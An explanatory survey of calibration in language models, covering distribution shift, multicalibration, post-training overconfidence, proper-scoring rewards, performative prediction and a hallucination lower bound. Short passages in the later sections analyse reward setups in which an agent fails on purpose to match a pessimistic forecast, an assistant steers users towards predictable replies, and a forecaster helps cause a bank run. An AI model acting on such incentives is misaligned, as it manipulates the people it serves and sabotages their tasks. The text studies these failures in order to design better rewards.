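For an excess of 20 nats, as in the earlier example of a 1,000-token document, the limit is above 1 for any N below about 1.3 billion. Chen and colleagues prove a much tighter limit for the model that fits a training sample best. For a simple family of models, this limit barely depends on length, even though they show that the excess loss can grow in proportion to length. This is because giving a text N times too little probability adds at least ln N to a model's log loss, so a model that did this to many training texts would not be the best fit. When they trained models on a reasoning task about graphs, the excess loss grew in proportion to text length, but the share of badly covered texts didn't.

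The theorem assumes that the model family contains the true distribution and that training finds the best fit. Chen and colleagues prove that with plain stochastic gradient descent, coverage can still get worse as sequences get longer, although limiting the size of each update removes the problem in the simple model family they study.

Good coverage doesn't prevent drift, because it concerns only the texts that people write. The model that switches to random tokens gives every 1,000-token human text at least 37 percent of its true probability, so no human text is badly covered, even for N = 3. Yet a single text drawn from this model has a 63 percent chance of ending in gibberish. Someone who draws ten and can recognise a sound text has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one.

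## Prompts unlike the training text, and text unlike the world

A forecaster is calibrated only with respect to a distribution, meaning a collection of cases, and an event to forecast. At best, training on log loss calibrates a base model's forecasts of the next token in text from the same source as its corpus. But users write their own prompts, which don't come from that source, and they usually want to know whether a statement is true, which is a different event.

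Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data people use it on. Users may ask the same sorts of questions as the corpus contains but in different proportions, or questions that the corpus hardly contains. Even where prompts resemble the corpus, the corpus may be wrong about the world.

### The same questions in different proportions

The model from the earlier example always forecasts 70 percent and is right on 90 percent of easy questions and 50 percent of hard ones. It is calibrated when the two kinds are equally common. A change in the mix makes it miscalibrated, even though the model and the right answer to each question stay the same. If hard questions make up 80 percent of the total, it is right only 58 percent of the time, so its forecasts are 12 points too high. If every question is hard, they are 20 points too high, and its log loss is 0.780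 nats, compared with 0.693 for a model that always forecasts 50 percent.

Multicalibration offers a partial remedy, because a new mix is only a reweighting of the old inputs, and an auditor can apply the same weights in advance. Let w(x) be the frequency of input x among the new cases divided by its frequency among the old ones. Suppose that w(x) is never more than B and that the event is as likely as before for each input. Then, for any auditor c,

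new average of c(x, v)(y − v) = old average of w(x)c(x, v)(y − v).

The right side equals B times the old average of

[w(x)c(x, v)/B] × (y − v).

The expression in square brackets lies between −1 and 1, so it is a possible auditor. If the class of auditors contains it and the model is multicalibrated on the old cases with error γ, the absolute value of this average is at most γ. The error on the new cases is then at most Bγ.

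When every question becomes hard, w is 2 for hard questions and 0 for easy ones, so B = 2. The auditor w/B is then 1 for hard questions and 0 for easy ones. The average of the error times w/B over the old mix is 0.1, and doubling this gives the actual error of 0.2 on the new mix.

The guarantee weakens quickly as B grows. The better correction for small groups carries over here too. If the forecasts on the new cases are off by b on average, moving each forecast in proportion to w(x) lowers the old squared loss by at least b²/B, so for large networks

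b ≤ √(B(α + ε)).

With α = 0 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.10 for B = 10 and 0.32 for B = 100. At B = 1,000 it reaches 1 and rules nothing out. If someone asks only about a topic that makes up one token in a million of the corpus, B is a million.

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) shows how to use this link to estimate averages in populations that a forecaster was not trained on. The usual method reweights the old data and needs new weights for each new population. Kim, Kern and colleagues proved that a single multicalibrated forecaster does almost as well, provided that its auditors include the right ratios or close approximations.

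They tested this on two large US health surveys by estimating what share of adults died within 15 years. The share was 27.7 percent in the first survey and 17.6 percent in the second, partly because the first included more old people. The table shows how far each method's estimate for the second survey was from the true rate when the method used outcomes only from the first.

| Method | Error, in percentage points |
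|---|---|
| Use the first survey's rate | 10.1 |
| Reweight the first survey | 2.4 |
| Ordinary forecaster (many decision trees combined) | 1.1 |
| Same forecaster after multicalibration | 0.5 |

Multicalibration also reduced the error in 11 of the 12 groups they examined, but among people aged 75 and over it rose from 0.5 to 2.2 points. The distribution shift was mild by the standards of language models. The group that grew most went from 1.6 to 4.0 percent of the sample, a ratio of about 2.6.

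Kim and his co-authors then used voting surveys to create artificially extreme shifts. The ordinary forecaster's error grew steadily with the size of the shift. Multicalibration kept the error low when the auditors suited the shift, but auditors made from decision trees did badly when the ratio followed a smooth logistic formula. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) found a similar dependence in simulations with irregularly shaped groups, where simple linear auditors helped little and decision trees helped much more. It recommends building the expected shift into the auditors if it is known, and otherwise using more flexible auditors.

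A poor result after reweighting doesn't show which assumption failed. The right answers may have changed, the estimated ratios may be wrong, or the old data may not cover the new inputs. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a study of language models that grade answers, therefore treats these as separate hypotheses.

### Prompts that the corpus hardly contains

If some prompts never occur in the training distribution, w is infinite for them and the derivation gives no bound. Log loss doesn't constrain the model's forecasts after such prompts, so those forecasts depend on how the network generalizes from the training text.

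It is often hard to tell whether a mistake comes from an unfamiliar prompt. Kalai and colleagues think the question of which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead, may be rare enough in training data to mislead some models. They also consider unfamiliarity as a reason DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". But DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing first, counts letters reliably, so they suspect the larger problem was that V3 was a poor model for this task.

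Recent experiments show that good calibration on one set of questions may not carry over to another. In an extreme case, *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal states of models that answer questions about videos, to judge when a model had seen enough to answer. The classifiers' ECE was between 10 and 14 percentage points on familiar data and 81 points on an outside benchmark. Accuracy on that benchmark was 14 percent with the old decision threshold and 87 percent with a new one chosen using labelled examples from the benchmark. Because the forecasts came from added classifiers, these results are only indirect evidence about a model's own probabilities.

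*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained language models on one set of open-ended factual questions and measured their semantic calibration on another. Its method had a mean calibration error of 6.7 points across four models, compared with 8.5 for ordinary preference training. Label smoothing, which had reduced calibration error on exam questions in earlier work, did far worse here, with errors of up to 100 points. An error of 100 points means that on every question the model was either fully confident and wrong, or had zero confidence and was right.

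Changes of language also matter. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fitted confidence estimates on mathematics problems in some languages and tested them in others, for example between Romance and non-Romance languages. The models' raw token probabilities had an average error of 14 points, which the paper's method reduced to 8. A variant that relied on token probabilities was well calibrated on familiar data but worse than the raw probabilities on a different set of mathematics problems. *CALIBER* (2026) trained confidence estimates on mathematics and tested them on science and trivia questions. The estimates were still better than those from other methods, but they were noticeably miscalibrated.

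These studies mostly examine confidence that was trained or adjusted after pretraining, so they are better evidence about how well corrections transfer to other data than about base models. They are still relevant because developers who find a base model miscalibrated on some task will usually fit a correction on whatever labelled questions they have.

### What people write and what is true

Suppose 80 percent of the documents that address a claim repeat a misconception and the rest state the truth. After a prompt typical of those documents, a calibrated model gives the misconception a probability of 0.8, and its average log loss is 0.50 nats. A model that gave the misconception 0.2 and the truth 0.8 would have a loss of 1.33 nats, so training would push it towards the misconception. More data from the same source would only make the estimate of 80 percent more precise.

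*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that "this token comes next" and "this assertion is true" are different events, and that calibration on one implies nothing about calibration on the other. This is logically correct, but in practice the two events often coincide, because most people who write down the capital of Australia get it right. That is presumably why base models are calibrated on trivia questions, but it gives no assurance that they are calibrated on subjects where writers are often wrong.

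Text can also mislead when every writer tells the truth, because people choose what to mention. Suppose that 95 percent of bananas are yellow and the rest are green, and that writers mention the colour of one in 100 yellow bananas and 40 in 100 green ones. Out of 10,000 bananas, they would mention the colour of 95 yellow ones and 200 green ones. A model calibrated to this text would call a banana green 68 percent of the time. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Paik and colleagues which found that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green.

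Fiction has a similar effect. Someone who opens a locked door in a detective story is much more likely to find a body than someone who opens one in real life, and a model trained on both fiction and nonfiction has to predict both. If the user wants a detective story, the distribution of words is the right target and there is no further fact to get right, as Wagner and Abend note of text completion in general.

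Reweighting the inputs can't repair a misconception. The derivation above assumed that each input has the same right answer in both sets of cases, but here the same prompt has one answer in the text and another in the world. Researchers call this concept shift, and it also happens when a fact changes after the training data end. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift*, point out that no single forecaster can then be best on every distribution, because the best forecast depends on the distribution.

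One extension of multicalibration uses auditors that look at the outcome as well as the input. If a forecaster passes these auditors for all the relevant frequency ratios, no post-processing of its forecasts can lower its loss much in any of the new settings. But such a forecaster may not exist. In the misconception example, let v be the forecast probability that the next statement is the misconception. Calibration to the text requires v = 0.8, while passing the auditor that reweights the text to match the world requires v = 0. Any single value of v differs from one of these by at least 0.4. A forecaster can satisfy both requirements only if something in the prompt shows which setting it is in.

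### Prompts that suggest a kind of document

Real prompts often do contain such information. A model's probability for an answer is an average over the kinds of document that the prompt could have come from:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(kind | prompt) × P(answer | kind, prompt).

Suppose that forum posts repeat the misconception 90 percent of the time and exam answer keys 5 percent of the time. If a plainly worded question has an 88 percent chance of coming from a forum and a 12 percent chance of coming from an answer key, the misconception gets a probability of about 0.80. Formatting the same question as an exam, with an answer key to follow, might lower the chance of a forum post to 5 percent and the probability of the misconception to about 0.09. Each forecast is calibrated with respect to the texts that follow its prompt, and the model's knowledge is the same in both cases.

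In their tests of semantic calibration, Nakkiran and colleagues began every prompt with five worked examples, which make the text look like a quiz with reliable answers. A user who types a bare question may get a different distribution of answers, so the measured calibration may not carry over. A carelessly worded prompt could also make the text look like it came from a careless source.

Even without any misconceptions, the correct probability depends on the form of the prompt. Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails. The table assumes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and that people who write about coin tosses mention heads in 70 percent of cases.

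| What the user wants | Correct probability for "heads" |
|---|---|
| A sentence like those people write | 70% |
| The single best guess | 100% |
| The chance of heads | 60% |

If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, always guessing heads is right 60 percent of the time, while guessing heads on a random 60 percent of tosses is right only 52 percent of the time. Sensible people asked to predict the toss will therefore all say heads. If the corpus contains their predictions, a base model that gives "heads" a probability of nearly 100 percent when asked for a prediction is calibrated to that text, even though the coin's probability of heads is 60 percent. Wagner and Abend also cite evidence that models favour heads even when the prompt describes the coin as fair.

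One recommendation is to ask the model to write out the probability, as in "60 percent", instead of reading it from the token probabilities. This avoids confusing the chance of an event with the chance that somebody mentions it. But a written probability is also text, and pretraining fits it to the numbers that people would write in that context. It will be accurate if those people were well calibrated, or if later training rewards accuracy.

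### Imitated falsehoods

TruthfulQA, published in 2021, made this problem well known by showing that language models repeat common falsehoods. It has since become clearer which errors a model might discount by itself.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that matched the corpus would split its probability equally between correct and wrong solutions. The errors were random in one condition, and in the other they came from applying the same false rule to every problem of a given type.

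When the errors were random, the largest of these models, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions 59 percent of the probability. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solutions. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, the correct solutions got between 43.5 and 48.8 percent at every model size. These shares were below 50 percent mainly because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities.

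Krestnikov also shows why earlier tests exaggerated the preference for truth. Those tests checked whether a model gave the correct answer a higher probability than one wrong answer. If the correct answer has a probability of 50 percent and ten wrong answers have 5 percent each, the correct one is more probable in every comparison, even though the model is wrong half the time. The 86-million-parameter model scored 87 percent on this test.

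In larger models (418 million to 3.08 billion parameters), the result depended on whether the model could learn which wrong answer each problem would have. When it could, the correct answer's share fell from 55 percent to 43 percent. One false rule didn't fit the pattern. It changed only the first multiplication in each solution, and the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct solutions a 55.6 percent share. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

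This is one preprint about small models and simple mathematics, but it suggests that log loss does little to remove errors that follow a pattern. Popular misconceptions usually follow one, since people repeat the same mistake. When errors were random, the model preferred correct solutions, but this was also a departure from calibration to the text, because half of the solutions in the corpus were wrong. If the model gave every correct solution a probability of exactly 59 percent, changing that to 50 percent to match the corpus would lower its loss by about 0.016 nats per problem.

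Kalai and colleagues report that post-training reduces some of the errors base models copy from their corpus, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. When a model stops repeating a popular misconception, its log loss on the original corpus gets worse.

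## Training on rewards, and on data the model has influenced

In post-training, reinforcement learning often replaces log loss with a reward for each answer the model gives. For mathematics and programming, the reward is often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Suppose a model can't distinguish between certain questions, and on these answer A is right 70 percent of the time and answer B 30 percent. If the model gives A with probability q, its expected reward is

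0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q.

The expected reward rises linearly with q, so it is highest at q = 1. A calibrated model, with q = 0.7, earns 0.58 on average, while a model that always answers A earns 0.70. The expected reward is one minus the linear penalty from the coffee example, and that penalty isn't proper for the same reason.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this effect distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if the reward captured exactly what people want and training were complete, because the model with the highest expected reward produces only the best text.

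### A penalty for leaving the base model

Developers often limit the collapse by penalising the model for moving away from the base model. Training then maximises

Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖π),

where π(y) is the base model's probability for answer y, q(y) is the new probability, r(y) is the expected reward and β sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

q*(y) = π(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π(y) e^(r(y)/β) over all answers. Each answer's probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

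*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a short proof. Rearranging the formula for q* gives r(y) = β ln [q*(y)/π(y)] + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, it becomes

β ln Z − β KL(q‖q*).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when q = q*, so q* is the only maximum.

In the example, the base model is calibrated, so it gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, these probabilities are also the expected rewards. At β = 0.1, the odds of A rise by a factor of e^(0.4/0.1), or about 55, from 2.3 to 127.

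| | Probability of A | Chance that a sampled answer is right | Log loss, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.611 |
| β = 1 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.627 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.670 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.462 |

A is right 70 percent of the time in every row, but at β = 0.1 the model is 99 percent confident in it. Developers still train this way because a user who asks once gets a right answer more often, as the third column shows.

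Korbak and his co-authors interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. In the example, this counts the same evidence twice. The 0.7 already reflects all the information the base model has about whether A is right, and the reward then multiplies the odds as if there were new evidence.

The formula preserves the order of the confidences. At β = 0.1, it turns 60 percent into 92, 70 into 99.2 and 90 into 99.996. Temperature scaling with T = 5.7 would turn these into 60, 70 and 86 percent. In this idealised case the overconfidence is therefore mostly reversible, but only for someone who can read the exact probabilities. Someone who could only sample answers would hardly be able to distinguish the two highest confidences, because fifty samples would all agree about two times in three at 99.2 percent and almost always at 99.996.

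Some rewards harm calibration less. If the goal is only to stop a model from swearing, developers can aim for the base model's distribution with texts that contain swearing removed. As Korbak and colleagues point out, all the other texts then keep their relative probabilities.

The formula describes the end point of training, which real training may not reach. Hubinger and colleagues note that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a certain distance from the base model. The reward may also come from a second model trained to predict which of two texts people prefer. A 2025 study by Leng and others, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that such reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are right. Training on their scores would then make a model sound confident even where it gives the possible answers equal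 probability.

### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 made the problem widely known in 2023. On a subset of the MMLU exam questions, the model's calibration error rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after it. OpenAI based the reward on human feedback, but didn't publish enough detail to show which stage of post-training caused the increase.

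Calibration also worsened in later measurements on open models. In the six models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, instruction tuning raised calibration error by 13.1 points on average, and putting the questions in the chat format that these models use in practice added another 2.7.

They also found what they call an ownership bias. They showed each model a question with one of the four possible answers, either as the model's own earlier message or as the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. When the answer appeared as their own, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident on average, depending on how the researchers asked, and their calibration error was 10 to 26 points higher. Presenting the model's answer as the user's is a simple way to get a better confidence estimate. The formula for rewards doesn't account for this bias, because the answer is the same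 in both cases.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) tried to restore calibration in Qwen3 models that had already been through reinforcement learning. For open-ended questions, it sampled answers from the model, kept the correct ones and trained on them with supervised fine-tuning, which uses log loss. The average calibration error was 3.4 points after this fine-tuning and 13.5 after further reinforcement learning. The small improvement from further reinforcement learning came from higher accuracy, not better-judged confidence. This fits the Mistral comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, in which preference training harmed calibration more than supervised fine-tuning did. *BaseCal* (2026) recovers better confidence estimates from a post-trained model's internal states, using the base model as a guide, which suggests that post-training hides some of the information instead of erasing it.

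The usual development process would not catch the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that developers generally don't measure calibration and that most benchmarks reward guessing.

### Proper scoring rules as rewards

Reinforcement learning can also use a proper scoring rule. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a reward for choosing from a fixed list of options. The model samples option a with probability p(a) and receives

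c(a) − p(a),

where c(a) is 1 if the option was right and 0 if not. Training changes the parameters in the direction that makes the sampled option more probable, in proportion to the reward. Writing ∇ for the slope with respect to the parameters, the average change is

Σ p(a) [c(a) − p(a)] ∇ ln p(a) = Σ [c(a) − p(a)] ∇p(a) = −½ ∇ Σ [p(a) − c(a)]².

The last sum is the Brier score, so training lowers it on average. If the model in the example gives A a probability of 0.99, the average reward is −0.29 for choosing A and +0.29 for choosing B, so training moves the probabilities back towards 0.7 and 0.3. Computing the reward requires only the result of the option the model chose. This is useful when, for example, a program sends a customer's message to one department and gets no feedback on whether another would have been better.

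This doesn't work directly for long written answers, because nobody can list the options. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead had the model write an answer followed by a numerical confidence. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between the confidence and that result. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to state is p, and the expected reward is then

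p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving its likeliest answer and stating its true chance of being right.

The choice of scoring rule matters here because the model picks the answer it will be scored on. Under the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Adding a reward for correctness prevents this with the Brier score but not with log loss, as the table shows for a model that states its true confidence.

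| Chance that the answer is right | Brier score alone | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With log loss, the deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward than the best available answer whenever the latter has less than about a 65 percent chance of being right. Giving correctness more weight would lower this threshold but could not bring it to zero, because log loss is unbounded. Damani and his co-authors prove that the method works with any bounded proper scoring rule if correctness has enough weight.

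They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of the paragraphs. Then they tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| | Accuracy, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Accuracy, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
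| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

These calibration errors are for confidences the model writes out, so the base model's 53 points don't conflict with the good calibration of base models' token probabilities. After training on correctness alone, the model's calibration errors of 37 and 46 points equal its error rates, as we would expect if it claimed to be certain nearly every time. Its calibration on similar questions improved only because it got more of them right.

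The same algorithm with a different reward produced well-calibrated confidences, so reinforcement learning itself did not cause the poor calibration. The prompts also differed, but this mattered much less than the reward. The model trained with the Brier score had to analyse its uncertainty in writing. Leaving out this analysis raised its calibration error only from 3 to 9 points, and adding it to the other model lowered that model's error only from 37 to 34.

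The method calibrates the model's stated confidence but not its distribution over answers. It still favours giving the likeliest answer every time, so agreement between samples would remain a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. The improvement also did not fully carry over to other datasets, where the calibration error was still large, at 21 points, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several incompatible answers to the same question.

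*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) tested five proper rewards for training models to forecast events. All the trained models had lower calibration errors and Brier scores than the base model. The model trained on log loss had the best log score and the one trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, as one would expect if none of the models reached the true probabilities.

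However, the training algorithm can distort even a proper reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) examines GRPO, a popular algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The division causes overconfidence even when the reward is based on log loss or the Brier score.

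For example, suppose an event happens 70 percent of the time and a group of forecasts is close to 0.7. Under log loss, raising a forecast slightly gains 1/0.7 = 1.43 per unit of increase if the event happens and loses 1/0.3 = 3.33 if it doesn't. Weighted by 0.7 and 0.3, these balance, so the forecasts should stay where they are. But the standard deviation of the group's rewards is proportional to 1.43 if the event happens and to 3.33 if it doesn't, so dividing by it makes the gain and the loss the same size. Training then pushes the forecasts up 70 percent of the time and down by the same amount 30 percent of the time, so they drift above 0.7.

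### When a forecast changes the outcome

Propriety also assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the forecast. The expected log loss is the entropy of the outcome plus the divergence between the true distribution and the forecast. Forecasting more accurately is the only way to lower the loss unless the forecaster can affect the entropy, in which case making the outcome more predictable also lowers it.

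Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI system's forecast of a bank run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money, which makes a run more likely. If the forecast is p, the chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

A forecast p is self-consistent if f(p) = p, meaning that it is correct once people have read it. Here, the self-consistent forecasts are 10, 60 and 90 percent.

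| Forecast | Chance of a run after the forecast | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.325 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.325 |
| 97.3% | 93.7% | 0.252 |

The lowest log loss comes from a forecast of about 97.3 percent, which isn't self-consistent. Raising the forecast from 90 percent to that level makes a run more certain, which lowers the loss by more than the forecast's inaccuracy raises it. Under the Brier score, the best forecast is 100 percent, although the chance of a run is then 94.6 percent.

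Even if a forecaster could make only self-consistent forecasts, log loss would favour the one with the most predictable outcome, whether or not that outcome was best for the bank's customers. In the example, forecasts of 10 and 90 percent have the same expected loss. If the lowest self-consistent forecast were 12 percent instead of 10, its expected loss would be 0.367, and the forecaster would do better by announcing 90 percent and helping to cause the run.

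Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with only one self-consistent forecast where another forecast scores better. They also prove that, under mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In 948 random simulations with five possible outcomes, the forecast with the best Brier score was on average 0.10 away from the probabilities that resulted from it.

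The error is small if the forecast has little influence on the outcome. For a yes/no event under the Brier score, if changing the forecast by 10 points never moves the true chance by more than 1 point, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most 5 points. Special scoring rules can make the error arbitrarily small for yes/no events, but they penalise the same mistake vastly more at some probabilities than at others. No proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more outcomes.

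A self-consistent forecast may not exist. Suppose regulators rescue the bank and prevent a run whenever the published probability of a run is above 50 percent. Otherwise they do nothing, and the bank fails in a run. No forecast then matches the resulting probability of a run, which is zero after any forecast above 50 percent and one after any other. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls such cases self-defeating prophecies.

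### Fixed corpora and live training

Pretraining on a fixed corpus mostly avoids this problem. People wrote the documents before training began, so the model's forecast of a token can't change which token comes next. Log loss is then proper, and no update rewards the model for influencing anything.

A model can still influence later training data, because people publish text written with it and developers train the next model on that text. This resembles a forecaster who repeatedly revises the forecast to match what happened after the last one. In the bank example, the revisions lead to 10 percent if the starting forecast is below 60 percent and to 90 percent if it is above. Oesterheld et al. prove that several procedures of this kind lead to self-consistent forecasts under suitable conditions. The starting forecast determines which one the procedure reaches, so the forecaster has no incentive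 to seek out a predictable outcome. The Alignment Forum post *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* warns that searching for a self-consistent forecast could still lead to bad outcomes.

Self-consistency doesn't guarantee that a model matches human writers either. Suppose people write A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, and half of each new corpus comes from the previous model. If users sample at T = 1, the model's probability for A stays at 0.7. If they sample at T = 0.5, it rises with each generation and settles at about 0.83. The final model is calibrated to its corpus, but that corpus has a larger share of A than people would write.

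Several training setups would directly reward a model for influencing what it predicts. If developers released many versions of a forecaster and kept the one whose public forecasts scored best, they would favour versions that made events more predictable, even if each had trained only on old data. Similarly, an assistant rewarded for predicting a user's next message over a whole conversation could earn more reward by steering the user towards predictable replies.

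Agents that forecast their own success also influence the outcome. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewards agents for stating an accurate chance of success at each step of a task. With success probability p and stated confidence c, the expected Brier reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The middle term is fixed only if the agent can't change p. An agent with a 50% chance of success would get a reward of 0.75 by forecasting honestly and trying its best, but 1 by forecasting failure and failing on purpose. The reward for forecasting is therefore safe only alongside a large enough reward for success, as in the method of Damani and colleagues.

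Training on live data is a problem only if the model's forecasts affect the outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on questions about future events, with the Brier score as the reward once the outcomes are known, and reports that their forecasts improved. Such practice forecasts can't affect the events as long as nobody acts on them. If people used the same agents' forecasts to make decisions and training continued on the results, the reward would no longer be proper. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) raises the further possibility that a model trained only on historical data might, because of how it generalised, choose forecasts for their effect on the outcome once deployed. Log loss on the corpus couldn't rule this out, since the model had no power to change any outcome in the corpus.

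## The lower bound on hallucination for calibrated models

Suppose someone asks a language model for the birthday of a person whose birthday it never saw in training. If we ignore leap years and the slight unevenness of births, the best forecast gives each date a probability of 1/365. This forecast is calibrated, because one in 365 of the dates given that probability is right, and without more information no other forecast has a lower expected log loss. But the answer is a single date sampled from this forecast, and it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

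When many dates are equally likely to be correct, a model can have exactly the right probabilities and still write a false sentence almost every time. This is possible because calibration is a property of the probabilities, not of any single sentence sampled from them. Lowering the sampling temperature doesn't help, because equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature. A reader can see the model's uncertainty only by inspecting the probabilities or sampling many answers. In 50 samples from the ideal model, the most common date would usually appear twice, which amounts to a confidence of 4 percent.

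Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. This illustrates the problem but isn't evidence about base models, which the theorems that follow concern, because DeepSeek-V3 had gone through post-training.

### Facts without a pattern

Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. The inequality 572 < 120,523 is systematic, because a model that has learned how numbers work can judge it even if nobody ever wrote it down. An arbitrary fact follows from no rule, as in their example of a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A phone keyboard can sensibly suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model made up complete sentences of this kind, almost all of them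 would be false.

Their theorem covers only arbitrary facts, in a setting that excludes the usual explanations for hallucination. Documents come independently from a fixed distribution, each contains at most one arbitrary statement, and every statement in them is true. The model writes without a prompt, so a misleading question can't cause its errors. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, note that the framework has no separate notion of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it has nonzero probability under the document distribution, and as a hallucination otherwise.

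### How much the corpus leaves out

A calibrated model should write about new facts roughly as often as people do. The resulting error rate depends on the missing mass, the probability that the next document states a fact that appears nowhere in the training data.

Nobody can count facts that haven't appeared yet, but a method due to Alan Turing, which Good published in 1953, estimates their total probability from the facts that appeared exactly once. Take one document out of the corpus and check whether the others state its fact. They don't if the fact is a singleton, and they do otherwise. If we repeat this for every document, the share of documents whose fact would have been new is the singleton rate:

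singleton rate = (number of facts that appear exactly once) / (number of documents).

Suppose ten documents each give a birthday. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three each give a different obscure person's. The singleton rate is 3/10, so we expect about 30 percent of further documents to give the birthday of someone who is not in the first ten.

The estimate is unreliable with ten documents but improves quickly with more. With a million documents, the singleton rate has a 99 percent probability of being within 0.7 percentage points of the missing mass, whatever the distribution of facts.

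### Calibration for generated statements

Let p(y) be the probability that a document states y, and let q(y) be the probability that the model's text states y, in any wording. Put all the statements with the same q(y) into one group. Kalai and Vempala call the model calibrated if, for every value z,

average of p(y) over the statements with q(y) = z is equal to z.

Suppose there are 100 possible statements. Two are true, and people write each of them half the time. The table shows four models.

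| Model | Calibrated? | Share of its statements that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Gives each true statement 0.5 | yes | 0% |
| Gives one true statement 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 99 | yes | 49.5% |
| Gives every statement 0.01 | yes | 98% |
| Always writes the same true statement | no | 0% |

The second model has information about one fact but none about which of the other statements is true. The average true probability in the group of 99 is 0.5/99, exactly what the model assigns to each statement. The fourth model never hallucinates, but it writes its one statement twice as often as people do.

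Miscalibration is half the sum, over all groups, of the absolute difference between the group's total probability under the model and its true total probability. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.5 for the fourth model.

Kalai and Vempala's definition of calibration covers the whole distribution of statements, whereas semantic calibration concerns only a model's leading answers. They acknowledge that computing miscalibration under their definition is often infeasible, because each fact can be worded in so many ways.

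### Kalai and Vempala's bound

For any training method, with at least 99 percent probability over the training data,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where n is the number of documents and the fraction compares the number of true statements with the number of false ones.

In the proof, a calibrated model must give unseen statements, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the true distribution, which the singleton rate estimates. The model can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and since the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, nearly all of this probability goes to false statements.

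Kalai and Vempala suggest that perhaps half of all posts about people's lunches state a fact that appears only once. With a million such posts and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the last two terms of the bound are 0.0003 and 0.007. A calibrated model would then hallucinate in at least 49 percent of the lunch posts it writes.

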